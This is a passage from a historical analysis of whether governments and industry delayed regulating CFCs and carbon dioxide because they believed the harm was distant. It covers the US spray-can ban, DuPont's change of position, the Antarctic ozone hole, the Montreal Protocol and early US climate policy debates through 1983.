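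Both rules exempted essential uses. The FDA counted a use as essential only if no feasible alternative existed and the product brought the public a substantial benefit, such as medical treatment. A manufacturer's losses would not ordinarily justify an exemption. Few spray cans could pass this test, because hydrocarbon propellants, though flammable, cost less than CFCs, and many products could use a pump or a stick instead. Customers were already turning away from CFCs. After bad publicity, world use fell by about 15% between 1974 and 1975, with the entire drop occurring in the United States. By early 1978, Oregon and Minnesota had passed their own bans, and at least 27 other states had considered some kind of legislation.

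The low cost of giving up spray cans explains the ban better than any belief about timing does. Hoffmann and Klauder listed six options, including a ban on all uses of CFCs, but assessed in detail only doing nothing and three versions of a spray-can ban.

### Why Europe went more slowly

Other governments responded to the American findings in different ways. Canada announced in December 1976 that it would end nonessential use of CFCs in spray cans during 1978, and Sweden enacted a ban in January 1978. Japan and most European countries did not take similar steps at that time. In March 1980 the European Community, which made over 40% of the world's CFC-11 and CFC-12, required its members to cut the use of the two gases in spray cans by at least 30% from the 1976 level. Sales of the gases for spray cans had already fallen by 23% before the decision.

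The European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons on the Environment* (1980) comes close to giving the slowness of the harm as a reason to wait. It cited a British calculation that ending all CFC emissions in January 1983 instead of January 1979 would raise the greatest ozone loss from 0.5% to 0.6%. The Commission concluded that a delay of five years before any decision could "be reasonably accepted".

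The calculation supported waiting less strongly than it appeared to. The loss would stay that low only if emissions then stopped completely, which the Community was not planning. The Commission also concluded that five years would be too short to settle the scientific problem, because modellers could not build sufficiently realistic models of the atmosphere in that time. Waiting was therefore less useful than it seemed as a way to learn more before deciding.

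The Commission disagreed with the Americans mainly about how far to trust the models. British models predicted eventual ozone losses of 11 to 16%, close to the Academy's 16.5%, and the Commission thought the differences mattered little. But British scientists objected that the American conclusions rested on one-dimensional models, which represent the atmosphere as a single vertical column and leave out much of its movement. Measurements did not support the American case either, since they showed a slight rise in ozone over the northern hemisphere since 1963. The Commission said that nothing yet indicated a real effect of CFCs on the ozone layer. Officials who reasoned this way were waiting for proof, and would presumably have waited even if the models had predicted harm within a year.

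Europe's manufacturers also had more to lose. In 1978, spray cans accounted for 65% of CFC sales within the Community and 37% of the reporting companies' sales elsewhere, although the American phase-out had already lowered the second figure. European producers had more capacity than they could use. The Commission warned that a cut much deeper than 30% would probably cause social and economic problems for producers and allied industries, including the Italian mines that supplied the producers with fluorspar. Firms that filled the cans would have to invest heavily in fire precautions to switch to hydrocarbons, and some of the smaller ones might close.

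Switching away from CFCs was nevertheless possible. In 1979, only 10% of spray cans in the Netherlands contained them, compared with 70% in France and 68% in Britain. The three countries had the same forecasts and belonged to the same market, so differences in industry and national policy are a more likely explanation for the gap than different beliefs about how soon ozone would be lost.

### The plan to limit the other uses

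The American ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners, foams or solvents, and some of these uses were growing quickly. In the European Community, for example, sales of CFCs for foam plastics rose by 32% between 1976 and 1979. The growth in sales for foams and smaller uses offset about two-fifths of the fall in sales for spray cans.

In October 1980 the EPA announced that it was considering a limit on total American production of CFCs. It proposed to hold production at about its existing level, and one option was to let companies trade permits. The announcement was an early step that invited comments and imposed no requirements.

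The EPA published its notice about a year after the Academy's 1979 report moved the expected harm closer, which fits the timing explanation fairly well. But the same report also more than doubled the estimated size of the harm, and either change would have been reason enough to act.

In the same year, DuPont took the lead in setting up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose further limits. The Alliance brought together the companies that made CFCs and the far more numerous businesses that used them. Linden (1993), in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield that protects*, a magazine history of the dispute, calls this a masterstroke. A few large chemical companies had limited influence over Congress, but every congressional district had small firms that depended on CFCs. Senator John Chafee of Rhode Island remembered "a parade of CFC users" telling him what the limits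 would do to their refrigeration businesses. Partly because of this lobbying, support in Congress for further limits disappeared.

Ronald Reagan won the presidency a month after the EPA's notice. His appointees disliked regulation and distrusted international agreements. Anne Burford, who ran the agency in the early 1980s, regarded ozone depletion as an unsubstantiated scare. Many of the staff resigned, which left few people who knew the subject, and the plan went no further. DuPont had spent $15 million researching substitutes in the late 1970s, but it stopped nearly all of this work soon after the election because it expected no further regulation.

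### The industry's case for waiting

A year after the EPA's notice, the Chemical Manufacturers Association submitted its review of the science to a United Nations committee on the ozone layer. This review was the best example from these years of an argument for delay based on timing. The association correctly reported that estimates of eventual ozone loss had fallen from about 10% to about 6% within a year. When modellers also included carbon dioxide and jet exhaust, which both tended to raise calculated ozone levels, they predicted no significant change in total ozone until after 2000.

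The association also argued that governments would get enough warning. Three groups of statisticians, one of them at DuPont, had analysed ozone measurements from the 1970s and found increases of 0.8 to 1.7%, all within the margin of error. They believed they could detect a trend of 1 to 2% over a decade. The paper therefore described ozone monitoring as an early warning system that would let regulators wait until scientists understood the atmosphere well enough to predict it confidently, or until the measurements showed a significant fall.

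The argument is based on how far off the harm was, when it should have been based on whether the harm was further off than the lead time needed to prevent it. The Academy expected ozone to fall by about 0.1% a year at first, or 1% in a decade, which was the limit of what statisticians could detect. The loss might well have continued for ten years before anyone was sure of it. DuPont later estimated that producers would need about five years to bring substitutes to market in volume, and the loss would have kept growing for another ten years after releases stopped. Ozone would therefore have begun to recover about 25 years after the decline started, even if passing a law took no time.

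Monitoring could also have missed the loss. Cicerone discussed research suggesting that growing air traffic had added ozone at the height where airliners fly, perhaps enough to raise the total amount overhead by 1.5% during the 1970s. That would have hidden an equal loss in the stratosphere. He agreed that the eventual change in total ozone was very uncertain and might even be slight. But he saw no serious doubt that chlorine was strongly attacking ozone at a height of about 40 kilometres, and he warned that moving ozone from one height to another could itself affect the climate.

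The industry also argued that regulation could wait because the CFC market had stopped growing. All the Academy's forecasts assumed constant releases, so they were reassuring only if this was true. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist then at NASA, recalled DuPont's representatives repeatedly saying in meetings that the market was "mature". Linden reports that the claim persuaded influential scientists and made some of them feel less urgency about regulation. When Cicerone said in a 1984 lecture that the market was expanding, the Alliance's science adviser, a DuPont manager, told him that his figures were scandalously wrong.

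Cicerone was right. Output recovered after the recession of 1982 and grew by about 7% a year. At that rate, 22 years of production would release as much CFC as 50 years of constant production. The growth rate therefore affected the timing of the harm more than many of the disputed points of chemistry did. DuPont officials later said they had not known until 1986 that the market would grow, and that sales between 1980 and 1983 had looked flat. Watson came to believe that the industry had lied. Whether or not it had, a sales forecast from the companies with the most to lose had helped make the harm to the ozone layer look far off.

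### Forecasts, lobbying or the election?

A comparison of the three main decisions shows how little the forecast alone can explain.

| Decision | Forecast of eventual loss at the time | Cost of switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US spray cans, 1976–78 | About 7%, rising to 10.8–16.5% | Low for most products | Ban on nonessential uses |
| European spray cans, 1980 | 11–16.5% | Low for some producers, high for others | Cut of at least 30% |
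| Other US uses, 1980–81 | 16.5%, falling to about 6% | High, with few substitutes ready | No rule |

The belief that ozone loss would be slow was not enough to stop regulation. The strictest rule, the ban on CFCs in spray cans, began with one of the mildest forecasts. American agencies decided to act in 1976 on an expected ozone loss of about 7%, half of it 50 years away. They did nothing in 1981, when the expected loss was about 6%.

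The change of administration best explains why the EPA dropped its plan when it did. The agency had the legal power to act, since it had used the Toxic Substances Control Act against CFCs in spray cans only three years before. Burford thought the danger was unproven, which is different from thinking it distant, so a forecast of earlier harm probably would not have changed her mind. DuPont's decision to stop work on substitutes also supports this explanation. The company judged soon after the election that regulation was no longer likely, while estimates of ozone loss were still falling.

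The effect of the lobbying is harder to judge. The Alliance gave members of Congress a reason to leave CFCs alone, but the EPA could limit CFCs without a new law, and its new leaders needed little persuading not to. Lobbying probably did more to prolong the delay than to start it. The lobbyists also had a stronger argument than in 1976, because CFCs were harder to replace as refrigerants and solvents than as propellants.

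The forecasts made the delay easier to defend. Linden harshly criticizes both DuPont and the Reagan administration, but has little doubt that governments would have acted if scientists had given them a clear signal. Burford might not have acted even then, but the claim is plausible for Congress and for the scientists who accepted that the market was mature. An EPA more willing to regulate would also have had to defend an expensive rule while the forecast ozone loss fell from 16.5% to about 6% in two years. It might well have waited too, in good part because the estimates were falling. In 1984 the Academy lowered its figure again, to between 2 and 4%, a year before British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, which none of these forecasts had predicted.

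## What ended the delay on CFCs?

British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Scientists were still arguing about the cause of the hole when governments signed, and DuPont had come out in favour of worldwide limits a year earlier, in a statement that did not mention Antarctica. Both facts count against the obvious explanation that the hole frightened governments into acting because a loss expected to take decades had already happened.

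### What the models missed

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jon Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey compared ozone readings taken at its Halley station in the early 1980s with those from 1957 to 1973. They found that October ozone had fallen by about 30%. The loss appeared only in spring, which in Antarctica includes October. Its size, date, place and season all surprised scientists, as Douglass, Newman and Solomon explain in *The Antarctic ozone hole* (2014).

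Modellers had expected chlorine to do most of its damage about 40 kilometres up, where strong ultraviolet light supplies the single oxygen atoms that the known cycle needs. Lower down, they thought, most chlorine stayed locked in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. The Antarctic winter upsets both assumptions. Strong winds seal off the air over the pole, and at 20 kilometres the temperature stays below −80°C from mid-May to mid-October. Thin clouds form in the cold. On their particles, the two compounds react and give off chlorine gas, which even weak spring sunlight can split into atoms. These atoms then destroy ozone through a cycle that needs no free oxygen atoms:

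2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

This frees both chlorine atoms to start the cycle again. From late August, this cycle and a related one involving bromine destroy 1 to 2% of the ozone each day. By early October, almost no ozone remains at altitudes between 16 and 20 kilometres.

Expeditions had reported the clouds since about 1900, but nobody had connected them with ozone. This was what the European Environment Agency calls societal ignorance, because neither scientists nor officials knew of the connection. The Academy's estimate of an eventual 2 to 20% loss allowed for errors in the known reactions, but not for a missing one. Even an official who had planned for a 20% loss would have prepared for a gradual one.

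NASA had been watching the same region from space. Congress told the agency in 1975 to monitor the upper atmosphere, and in 1978 NASA launched Nimbus 7, a satellite with five instruments for the purpose, as Lambright recounts in *NASA and the Environment* (2005). NASA's software marked readings below 180 Dobson units as suspect. (The Dobson unit measures the ozone overhead, and 250 to 300 was normal for Antarctica before spring.) NASA kept these readings, contrary to a popular story that it missed the hole because the software deleted them. Its scientists had noticed the marked readings and were checking for a fault when the British paper appeared, and they soon confirmed the hole from the satellite record.

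The ozone hole damaged the industry's 1981 argument that monitoring would give early warning. Industry statisticians had been looking for a trend of 1 or 2% in a decade, but the first clear signal was a 30% loss in a place and season they had no particular reason to watch, and it barely changed global averages.

The Antarctic ozone hole barely affected the global forecasts either. In 1986 NASA and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, published an international assessment that still projected a global ozone loss of about 5 to 8% by the end of the twenty-first century. Its models left out the reactions on polar clouds, so they could not have predicted the hole. Officials therefore had no agreed theory to connect the slow loss forecast for the world with the fast loss measured over Antarctica.

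### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont was the largest CFC producer, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In the mid-1970s it told Congress and the agencies that they could safely delay regulation for two or three years while scientists settled the open questions. It also pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

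DuPont's reassessment began with sales figures. By the mid-1980s, growth in CFC sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the decline in sales for spray cans. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, ran models like those used in the international assessment, assuming that production would rise. They found significant ozone loss in almost every case and concluded that the world should hold CFC output at its existing level. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy that draws on interviews with company officials, reports that senior managers agreed.

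DuPont announced its new position that September. It saw no immediate danger at current emission levels, but it said that all the models now predicted significant ozone depletion if emissions grew to three to five times those levels. It did not say when emissions might grow that much. At 7% a year, roughly the growth rate since the 1982 recession, they would triple in 16 years and quintuple in 24. At 3% a year, these increases would take 37 and 54 years. The harm was therefore far off only if growth was slow, and DuPont no longer claimed that the market had stopped growing.

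DuPont had also stopped expecting quick answers from the science, and now thought that some "could take decades". Waiting for more evidence before acting therefore had little value, so by the company's own account its old argument for delay had failed, even though it still believed there was no immediate hazard. This was a belief about timing, but it concerned how long the research would take rather than how soon harm would occur.

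Maxwell and Briscoe think that money mattered more. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. The American spray-can ban had left producers with too many factories, and the price of CFCs, adjusted for inflation, had not risen for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for an estimated five to ten times as much and would be hard for small competitors to make. But customers would not pay more while they could still buy CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. A worldwide rule would also apply to DuPont's European rivals. American manufacturers had lost an estimated 20% of the global market because of the spray-can ban, which applied only in the United States.

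The commercial motive convincingly explains why DuPont preferred a treaty to American rules alone. It explains the timing less well, because profits on CFCs were already low in 1980, when DuPont was organising opposition to limits. The company also wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition when the EPA wanted ten, which does not suggest a rush to create a new market. By 1986, however, the political outlook had changed. Steed and the director of the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, the industry's lobby group, believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry moved first. Once DuPont expected to lose much of the CFC business anyway, it made sense to help shape the rules and sell the replacements.

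### Why governments agreed in 1987

Governments could negotiate limits on CFCs because they had already adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, two months before the British paper was published. The convention set no limits itself, but it gave governments a framework for adding them later. The discovery of the hole therefore cannot explain why countries began discussing the ozone layer, though it may explain why the talks produced binding limits so soon.

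Maxwell and Briscoe call the ozone hole "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". A hole was also easier to picture than a downward trend. In the spring of 1986, environmental groups demanded immediate cuts in CFCs, and one campaigner warned of an emergency that would make the Chernobyl nuclear accident look trivial. Lee Thomas, the new head of the EPA, said society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere.

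Although the main global forecast still showed a slow loss of ozone, Thomas's appointment revived regulation, which an earlier change of leadership had stopped in 1981. Under Thomas, the agency argued that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from building up, and it pressed for a complete phase-out within a decade. This renewed the threat of American regulation, which persuaded DuPont that a treaty was the better choice.

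DuPont had identified candidate substitutes by the late 1970s, so better substitutes do not explain when the delay ended. But once the company said publicly that it could supply them within about five years, other firms found it much harder to argue that a phase-out was impossible. The cost to users also turned out to be manageable, because the refrigerant was a small part of the price of a new refrigerator. Users worried mainly that a fast transition would leave them without CFCs for existing equipment.

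The treaty's terms came more from bargaining than from any forecast. European producers reluctantly accepted a ceiling, but only one high enough to let output keep growing, while the EPA wanted to end production. The treaty required a 50% cut, which by the EPA's figure was too small to stop chlorine from accumulating. DuPont, the largest producer, supported the treaty while still saying in public that the science justified a limit but not an immediate reduction. It accepted binding cuts while still believing that serious harm was some way off, which suggests that this belief had not been the main obstacle.

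### What negotiators knew about the hole

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, they knew that the ozone loss over Antarctica was real, large and recurring, but not that CFCs caused it. Farman and his colleagues had suggested CFCs from the start, but this was puzzling because most of the gases came from the northern hemisphere. Other scientists thought natural changes in the atmosphere might be responsible.

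Almost immediately afterwards, research aircraft flying into the ozone hole detected chlorine monoxide (ClO), which linked the loss to chlorine. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, confirmed the link. It also reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. This worried governments more than the link to chlorine did. The traditional models had predicted that such losses would come much later.

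| Date | What scientists could show | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| September 1986 | A hole of disputed cause; rising CFC output | DuPont supports a worldwide limit |
| September 1987 | The cause still in dispute | Governments agree to halve production |
| March 1988 | Chlorine linked to the hole; losses in the north | DuPont pledges to end production |
| June 1990 | The case against CFCs stronger still | Governments agree to a full phase-out by 2000 |

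McFarland had been the only industry member of the panel. As soon as the panel reported, he and Steed recommended that DuPont cut production, and on 24 March 1988 the company announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that managers had already set the direction in 1986 and that the panel only sped up the plan. The two accounts can both be true, since managers who had already decided that their future was in substitutes would have had little left to discuss.

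DuPont's 1988 pledge to stop making CFCs is the best example in the CFC case of a decision that followed a shorter estimate of the time until harm. The panel found that harm once expected decades later was already present over populated countries, and in little more than a week DuPont went from supporting a 50% cut to planning a complete exit. But the panel's findings also removed much of the doubt about whether CFCs were to blame. DuPont had always said that it would stop when the evidence was good enough, so it is at least as likely that DuPont acted because the harm was proven as because it was near.

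### Was the Montreal Protocol anticipatory?

The protocol only partly meets the narrow definition of anticipatory governance, though it is often cited as an example of precaution. Governments acted before scientists had established the cause of the hole, and before they had seen the harm the treaty was meant to prevent, which was global thinning of the ozone layer and the resulting skin cancer. But CFCs had been in use for about half a century, 13 years had passed since the first warning, and governments had already seen a dramatic loss of ozone. The 1990 decision to end production altogether was a response to harm, because it came after scientists had measured losses in the north.

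The original 50% cut was also far too small, and the protocol worked because governments kept tightening it as the evidence changed. At the London meeting in 1990, they set up a fund to help developing countries, which were quickly increasing their use of CFCs and objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. The United States later moved its own deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995, with encouragement from DuPont. Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the United Nations Ozone Secretariat. At their meeting in November 2026, they agreed on $695 million for the fund over the next three years.

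A company that expects to gain from regulation may help a treaty pass, but it cannot control how customers and governments respond. DuPont did not get everything it had hoped for. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, instead of waiting for a new solvent. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes.

### The world avoided

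In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA published a simulation of what would have happened without any limits. They let emissions of CFCs and similar compounds grow by 3% a year and ran an atmospheric model to 2065. NASA Earth Observatory's *What Might Have Been* gives the results:

| Year | Simulated world without limits |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 17% of global ozone gone; a hole over the Arctic every year as well as the Antarctic |
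| 2040 | Ozone below 220 Dobson units, the threshold for a "hole", across the world |
| 2050s | Ozone over the tropics collapses to near zero within six years |
| 2065 | Global ozone 67% below its 1970s level; ultraviolet radiation at the ground doubled |

The simulated collapse of tropical ozone surprised the modellers. Ozone warms the air around it by absorbing ultraviolet light, so losing ozone cooled the stratosphere. Stronger upward circulation over the tropics cooled it further. Clouds like those over Antarctica then formed above the equator and set off the same rapid destruction, so a gradual increase in chlorine again produced a sudden loss of ozone.

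The simulation probably exaggerates what the treaty prevented. It assumes that emissions would have grown by 3% a year, reaching about ten times their 1987 level by 2065, and it is hard to believe that governments would have done nothing as a hole opened over the Arctic. But 3% is modest compared with the 9% annual growth of the early 1970s. Richard Stolarski, one of the modellers, thought the exact quantities might be wrong but the basic result was clear. The simulation's early decades are the most useful because they depend least on the assumption that nobody reacts. In a similar simulation that Douglass and colleagues describe, Antarctica in October 2014 had about 80 Dobson units less ozone than it would have with the treaty, when the expected average was only about 150.

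### Recovery and the cost of the lost years

The concentration of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. In their 2022 assessment, the WMO and the United Nations Environment Programme expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, as WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports. These dates may change, as the full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

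A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring because unusually strong polar winds kept the air cold over a wider area. A research partner of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) estimated that the same weather would have produced a hole about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with 2000 levels of ozone-depleting chemicals. NOAA (2026) still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

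A gap in the Montreal Protocol may delay the ozone layer's recovery. The protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) projects leaks of 3.6% for the rest of the century if nothing changes. That would delay recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. The study's central estimate is recovery in 2073, compared with 2066 if only 0.5% leaked, as MIT's *regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery years* reports. Both dates are later than the WMO's date of 2040 for areas outside the poles, so the seven-year difference is more informative than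 either date.

The world-avoided simulation compares the treaty with no treaty, not with an earlier one, so it does not show how much harm the delay of the 1980s did. A rough calculation gives some idea. If world output grew by 7% a year from 1982, freezing it at the 1982 level would have avoided a little over one year's worth of production by the end of 1987. Halving it at the start of 1983 would have avoided about three and a half years' worth.

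CFC-12 stays in the atmosphere for an average of 102 years and CFC-11 for 52, so about 65% of the CFC-12 and 43% of the CFC-11 released in 1983 would remain in 2027. Governments agreed on worldwide cuts 13 years after the first warning. The Antarctic ozone layer will need almost 80 years from that agreement to recover from what factories released before and after it.

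## Did officials put off climate policy because warming seemed distant?

The United States took much longer to limit carbon dioxide than CFCs. Carbon dioxide, which comes mainly from burning coal, oil and natural gas, warms the planet by trapping heat. Scientists advising the White House warned about it in 1965, but the federal government didn't set binding limits until 2010, when it regulated emissions from new cars and light trucks. In the first half of those 45 years, many advisers thought serious warming was decades away, and some gave this as a reason to wait. In 1988 a NASA scientist told Congress that warming had already begun, but the first limits came 22 years later.

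### Early warnings without proposals for limits

In the 1950s, the belief that climate change was remote affected research rather than regulation. *Government* (2004), an essay from The Discovery of Global Warming by the physicist and historian Spencer Weart, recounts how the American military paid for much of the early science almost by accident. Officers had little interest in the global effects of carbon dioxide, which they expected to change the climate over centuries or not at all, but they paid for research on heat-seeking missiles and on the disposal of radioactive waste at sea. Scientists used the results to work out how the gas warms the air and how much of it the oceans absorb. Weart summarises the officers' attitude without quoting a document, so this is weak evidence of what any particular officer believed.

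The oceanographer Roger Revelle told a congressional committee in the late 1950s that rising carbon dioxide might cause severe climate shocks within a century. He later chaired the group that wrote the carbon dioxide section of *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee. The group expected the air to contain about 25% more carbon dioxide by 2000 than in the nineteenth century. A then-recent calculation implied that this would warm the planet by between 0.6°C and 4°C, depending on how water vapour responded, though the group thought these figures were probably too high. The group concluded that the increase in carbon dioxide might be enough to cause "measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate".

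The harm the group described was fairly close, since the year 2000 was only 35 years away, within the working life of a power station built in 1965. Yet the group did not propose burning less fuel. It asked the government to keep measuring carbon dioxide, improve its computer models and monitor temperatures in the stratosphere. It also wanted research on cancelling out the warming by floating small reflective particles on the oceans, and estimated that about $500 million a year might make the Earth 1% more reflective. Climate Files' *1965 President’s Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* points out that the committee suggested special taxes on polluters elsewhere in the same report. Its members were therefore not opposed to making industry pay.

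Revelle's group did not explain why it did not recommend burning less fossil fuel, but uncertainty about the effects is a more likely reason than a belief that they were far off. The group said it could not yet predict the effects in numbers and hoped to do so within two or three years. Average world temperatures had also fallen slightly between 1940 and 1960, even though more than 40% of all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels had entered the air in those years.

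Officials in the Nixon administration also knew of the problem. In July 1970 John Whitaker, an aide to the president, received papers on how people might be altering the climate. He thought it a "particularly hairy" problem, according to *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970*. Congress passed the Clean Air Act that year mainly to deal with pollution that voters could see and smell. Weart adds that most scientists, too, saw environmental questions as practical and immediate, and climate change as speculation. No agency was responsible for the climate. Distance mattered in a loose sense, because nearby harms took up attention that a future one might have received. But Weart describes no official who compared when the harm was expected with how long a response would take.

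### The synthetic fuels decision

American officials first had to consider carbon dioxide in a major energy decision in 1979. Oil was scarce and expensive, and in July President Carter proposed an $88 billion plan to make liquid fuel from coal and shale. These synthetic fuels would release more carbon dioxide than the fuels they replaced. The administration also wanted the country to burn three times as much coal by 1995.

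Two groups of scientists had just studied carbon dioxide. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) describes both studies, using archives and published reports. The first came from JASON, a group of scientists who met every year, usually to advise on defence. JASON's members calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 2 to 3°C and the poles by about 10°C. But they thought the uncertainties were so great that "now is not the proper moment to undertake far-reaching actions".

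The second study began with a *Washington Post* article in which Gordon MacDonald, the geophysicist who led the JASON work, argued that subsidies for synthetic fuels would be a mistake. Senator Abraham Ribicoff read it and asked the National Academy of Sciences for guidance. The Academy turned to Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His panel looked for any overlooked effect that would make the warming negligible and found none, but it thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by several decades.

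An official could easily have read that delay as extra time. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the study, warned in his introduction that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late. If the oceans take decades to warm, people feel the effects later, but by then past emissions have committed them to more warming. Policies to limit the harm therefore have to start further ahead of it.

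In October 1979, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the Academy for a further study, before the office's staff had read Charney's. One of its main questions was how far off the problem was. This is good evidence that officials thought the date mattered, but it does not show what they would have done with a different answer. Nierenberg and his co-authors think the White House was clearly worried that carbon dioxide might stall its energy legislation, and a distant date would have been convenient.

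In a well-known exchange from this period, an official asked when the effects would arrive and, presumably after being told forty years, answered, "Get back to me in thirty-nine." The remark also suggests that the official saw distance as a reason to wait, but a joke recalled in 2006, more than a quarter of a century later, is much weaker evidence than a memo.

In the surviving letters, officials gave other reasons. Ruth Clusen, an assistant secretary at the Department of Energy, had suggested that synthetic fuels would add only about 1% to the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, which she considered insignificant. The ecologist George Woodwell wrote to her that this did not justify making the problem worse. In April 1980 Frank Press, the president's science adviser, objected to another agency's draft report on carbon dioxide. He thought it a disservice to alarm the public about hazards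 "so speculative and uncertain" in the middle of an energy crisis. Clusen believed the synthetic fuels programme would do little harm and Press believed the harm was uncertain, but neither argued that there was plenty of time.

### Schelling's letter

The clearest argument based on timing came from scientists. The Academy asked Thomas Schelling, the Harvard economist, to lead a small committee on the social effects of carbon dioxide. Its members included Revelle, Woodwell and William Nierenberg, the physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. In an April 1980 letter, the committee wrote that the gas would raise very difficult political questions, most of which nobody yet knew enough to answer. It added, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

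The committee compared the speed of research with the speed of the harm and concluded that research would be faster. This is close to conclusive evidence that officials put off climate policy because warming seemed distant. However, the committee's members could only advise, and they did not account for the lead time, which is several decades for an energy system.

The letter also presented the choice as one between acting and waiting, when the government was about to subsidise synthetic fuels instead. In June 1980 Congress passed the Energy Security Act, which created a corporation to promote these fuels, with a goal of two million barrels a day by 1992. The same law ordered the Academy to spend three years studying the effects of carbon dioxide from those fuels and other sources. MacDonald had argued the previous summer that the country should try to understand the consequences before committing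 so much money. His reasoning was much like Arrow and Fisher's about developing a valley. Subsidising new coal plants would be hard to reverse, so an official who wanted to keep options open while learning more had a reason to hold off on them.

The belief that there was time therefore cannot by itself explain the synthetic fuels decision. It might explain why the government set no limits on existing fuels, but the government sought to speed up the use of dirtier ones because of the energy crisis. Oil then became cheaper and the politics changed, and by 1983 the programme had effectively ended, for reasons that had little to do with the climate.

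### What members of Congress said in 1982

Congress returned to the subject in March 1982, when two House subcommittees heard evidence on the greenhouse effect. Their opening exchange, printed in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1982), gives an unusually frank account of why lawmakers were waiting.

Robert Walker, a Republican from Pennsylvania, complained that he had heard the same evidence in each of his five years on the committee. He asked how often researchers had to confirm a problem before the government started on a remedy. Al Gore, a Democrat from Tennessee who later became vice president, replied that the sweeping measures needed would "challenge the political will of our civilization", so Congress would need more certainty than usual before taking them. Walker agreed. He may have been more interested in saving research money than in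 cutting emissions, since he also remarked that every federal research project seemed to end by recommending more research.

Some members did mention that the harm was far off. William Carney, a Republican from New York, spoke of effects "one or two or three or maybe even four decades from now", but he raised them as a reason to pay attention to present decisions. James Scheuer, the chairman, placed a large rise in temperature 100 years away and then, moments later, in "the next generation or two". If legislators were basing their decisions on when the harm would arrive, their estimates were imprecise.

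Scheuer also pointed out that Congress delayed over harms that were already present. The Surgeon General had linked tobacco to about 300,000 American deaths a year, yet the industry's supporters in Congress were still asking for more proof. Congress had also delayed on acid rain, which was already falling. In Scheuer's experience, the evidence had to be overwhelming before Congress would act on any of these problems. His comparison considerably weakens the timing explanation, because Congress could have delayed climate policy even if warming had not seemed distant.

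The Reagan administration's budget was a further sign that officials were not following Schelling's reasoning, since a government that waits in order to learn more should fund the research. According to Scheuer, members had asked for $17 million for carbon dioxide research and the administration had cut this to about $4 million. The Academy's study had also stood almost idle for most of a year because its funding did not arrive until the summer of 1981.

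### Two reports in one week

The Academy published its study, *Changing Climate*, in October 1983, two days after the EPA released *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*, by Stephen Seidel and Dale Keyes. The two reports gave the government different dates for the same harm.

| | *Changing Climate* (Academy) | *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?* (EPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide doubles | Around 2070 | By 2060 |
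| Warming | 1.5 to 4.5°C for a doubling, more likely towards the lower end | 2°C by about 2040, more than 5°C by 2100 |
| Sea-level rise | About 70 cm in 100 years | 48 to 380 cm by 2100 |
| Advice | Much more research, including on alternative fuels; no early change in energy policy | Research on adapting to a warmer climate and on how sensitive it is |
| Reception | Wide and mostly friendly coverage; the administration cited it | The administration dismissed it as overblown |

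The Academy's date came from a new method. Forecasters had usually assumed that fossil fuel use would grow at a steady rate, commonly 4.3% a year, which implied that atmospheric carbon dioxide would double by about 2035. For the Academy's report, the economists William Nordhaus and Gary Yohe gave low, medium and high values to population growth, economic growth and the ease of replacing fossil fuels, and ran many combinations. In the average case, carbon dioxide doubled around 2070, 35 years later.

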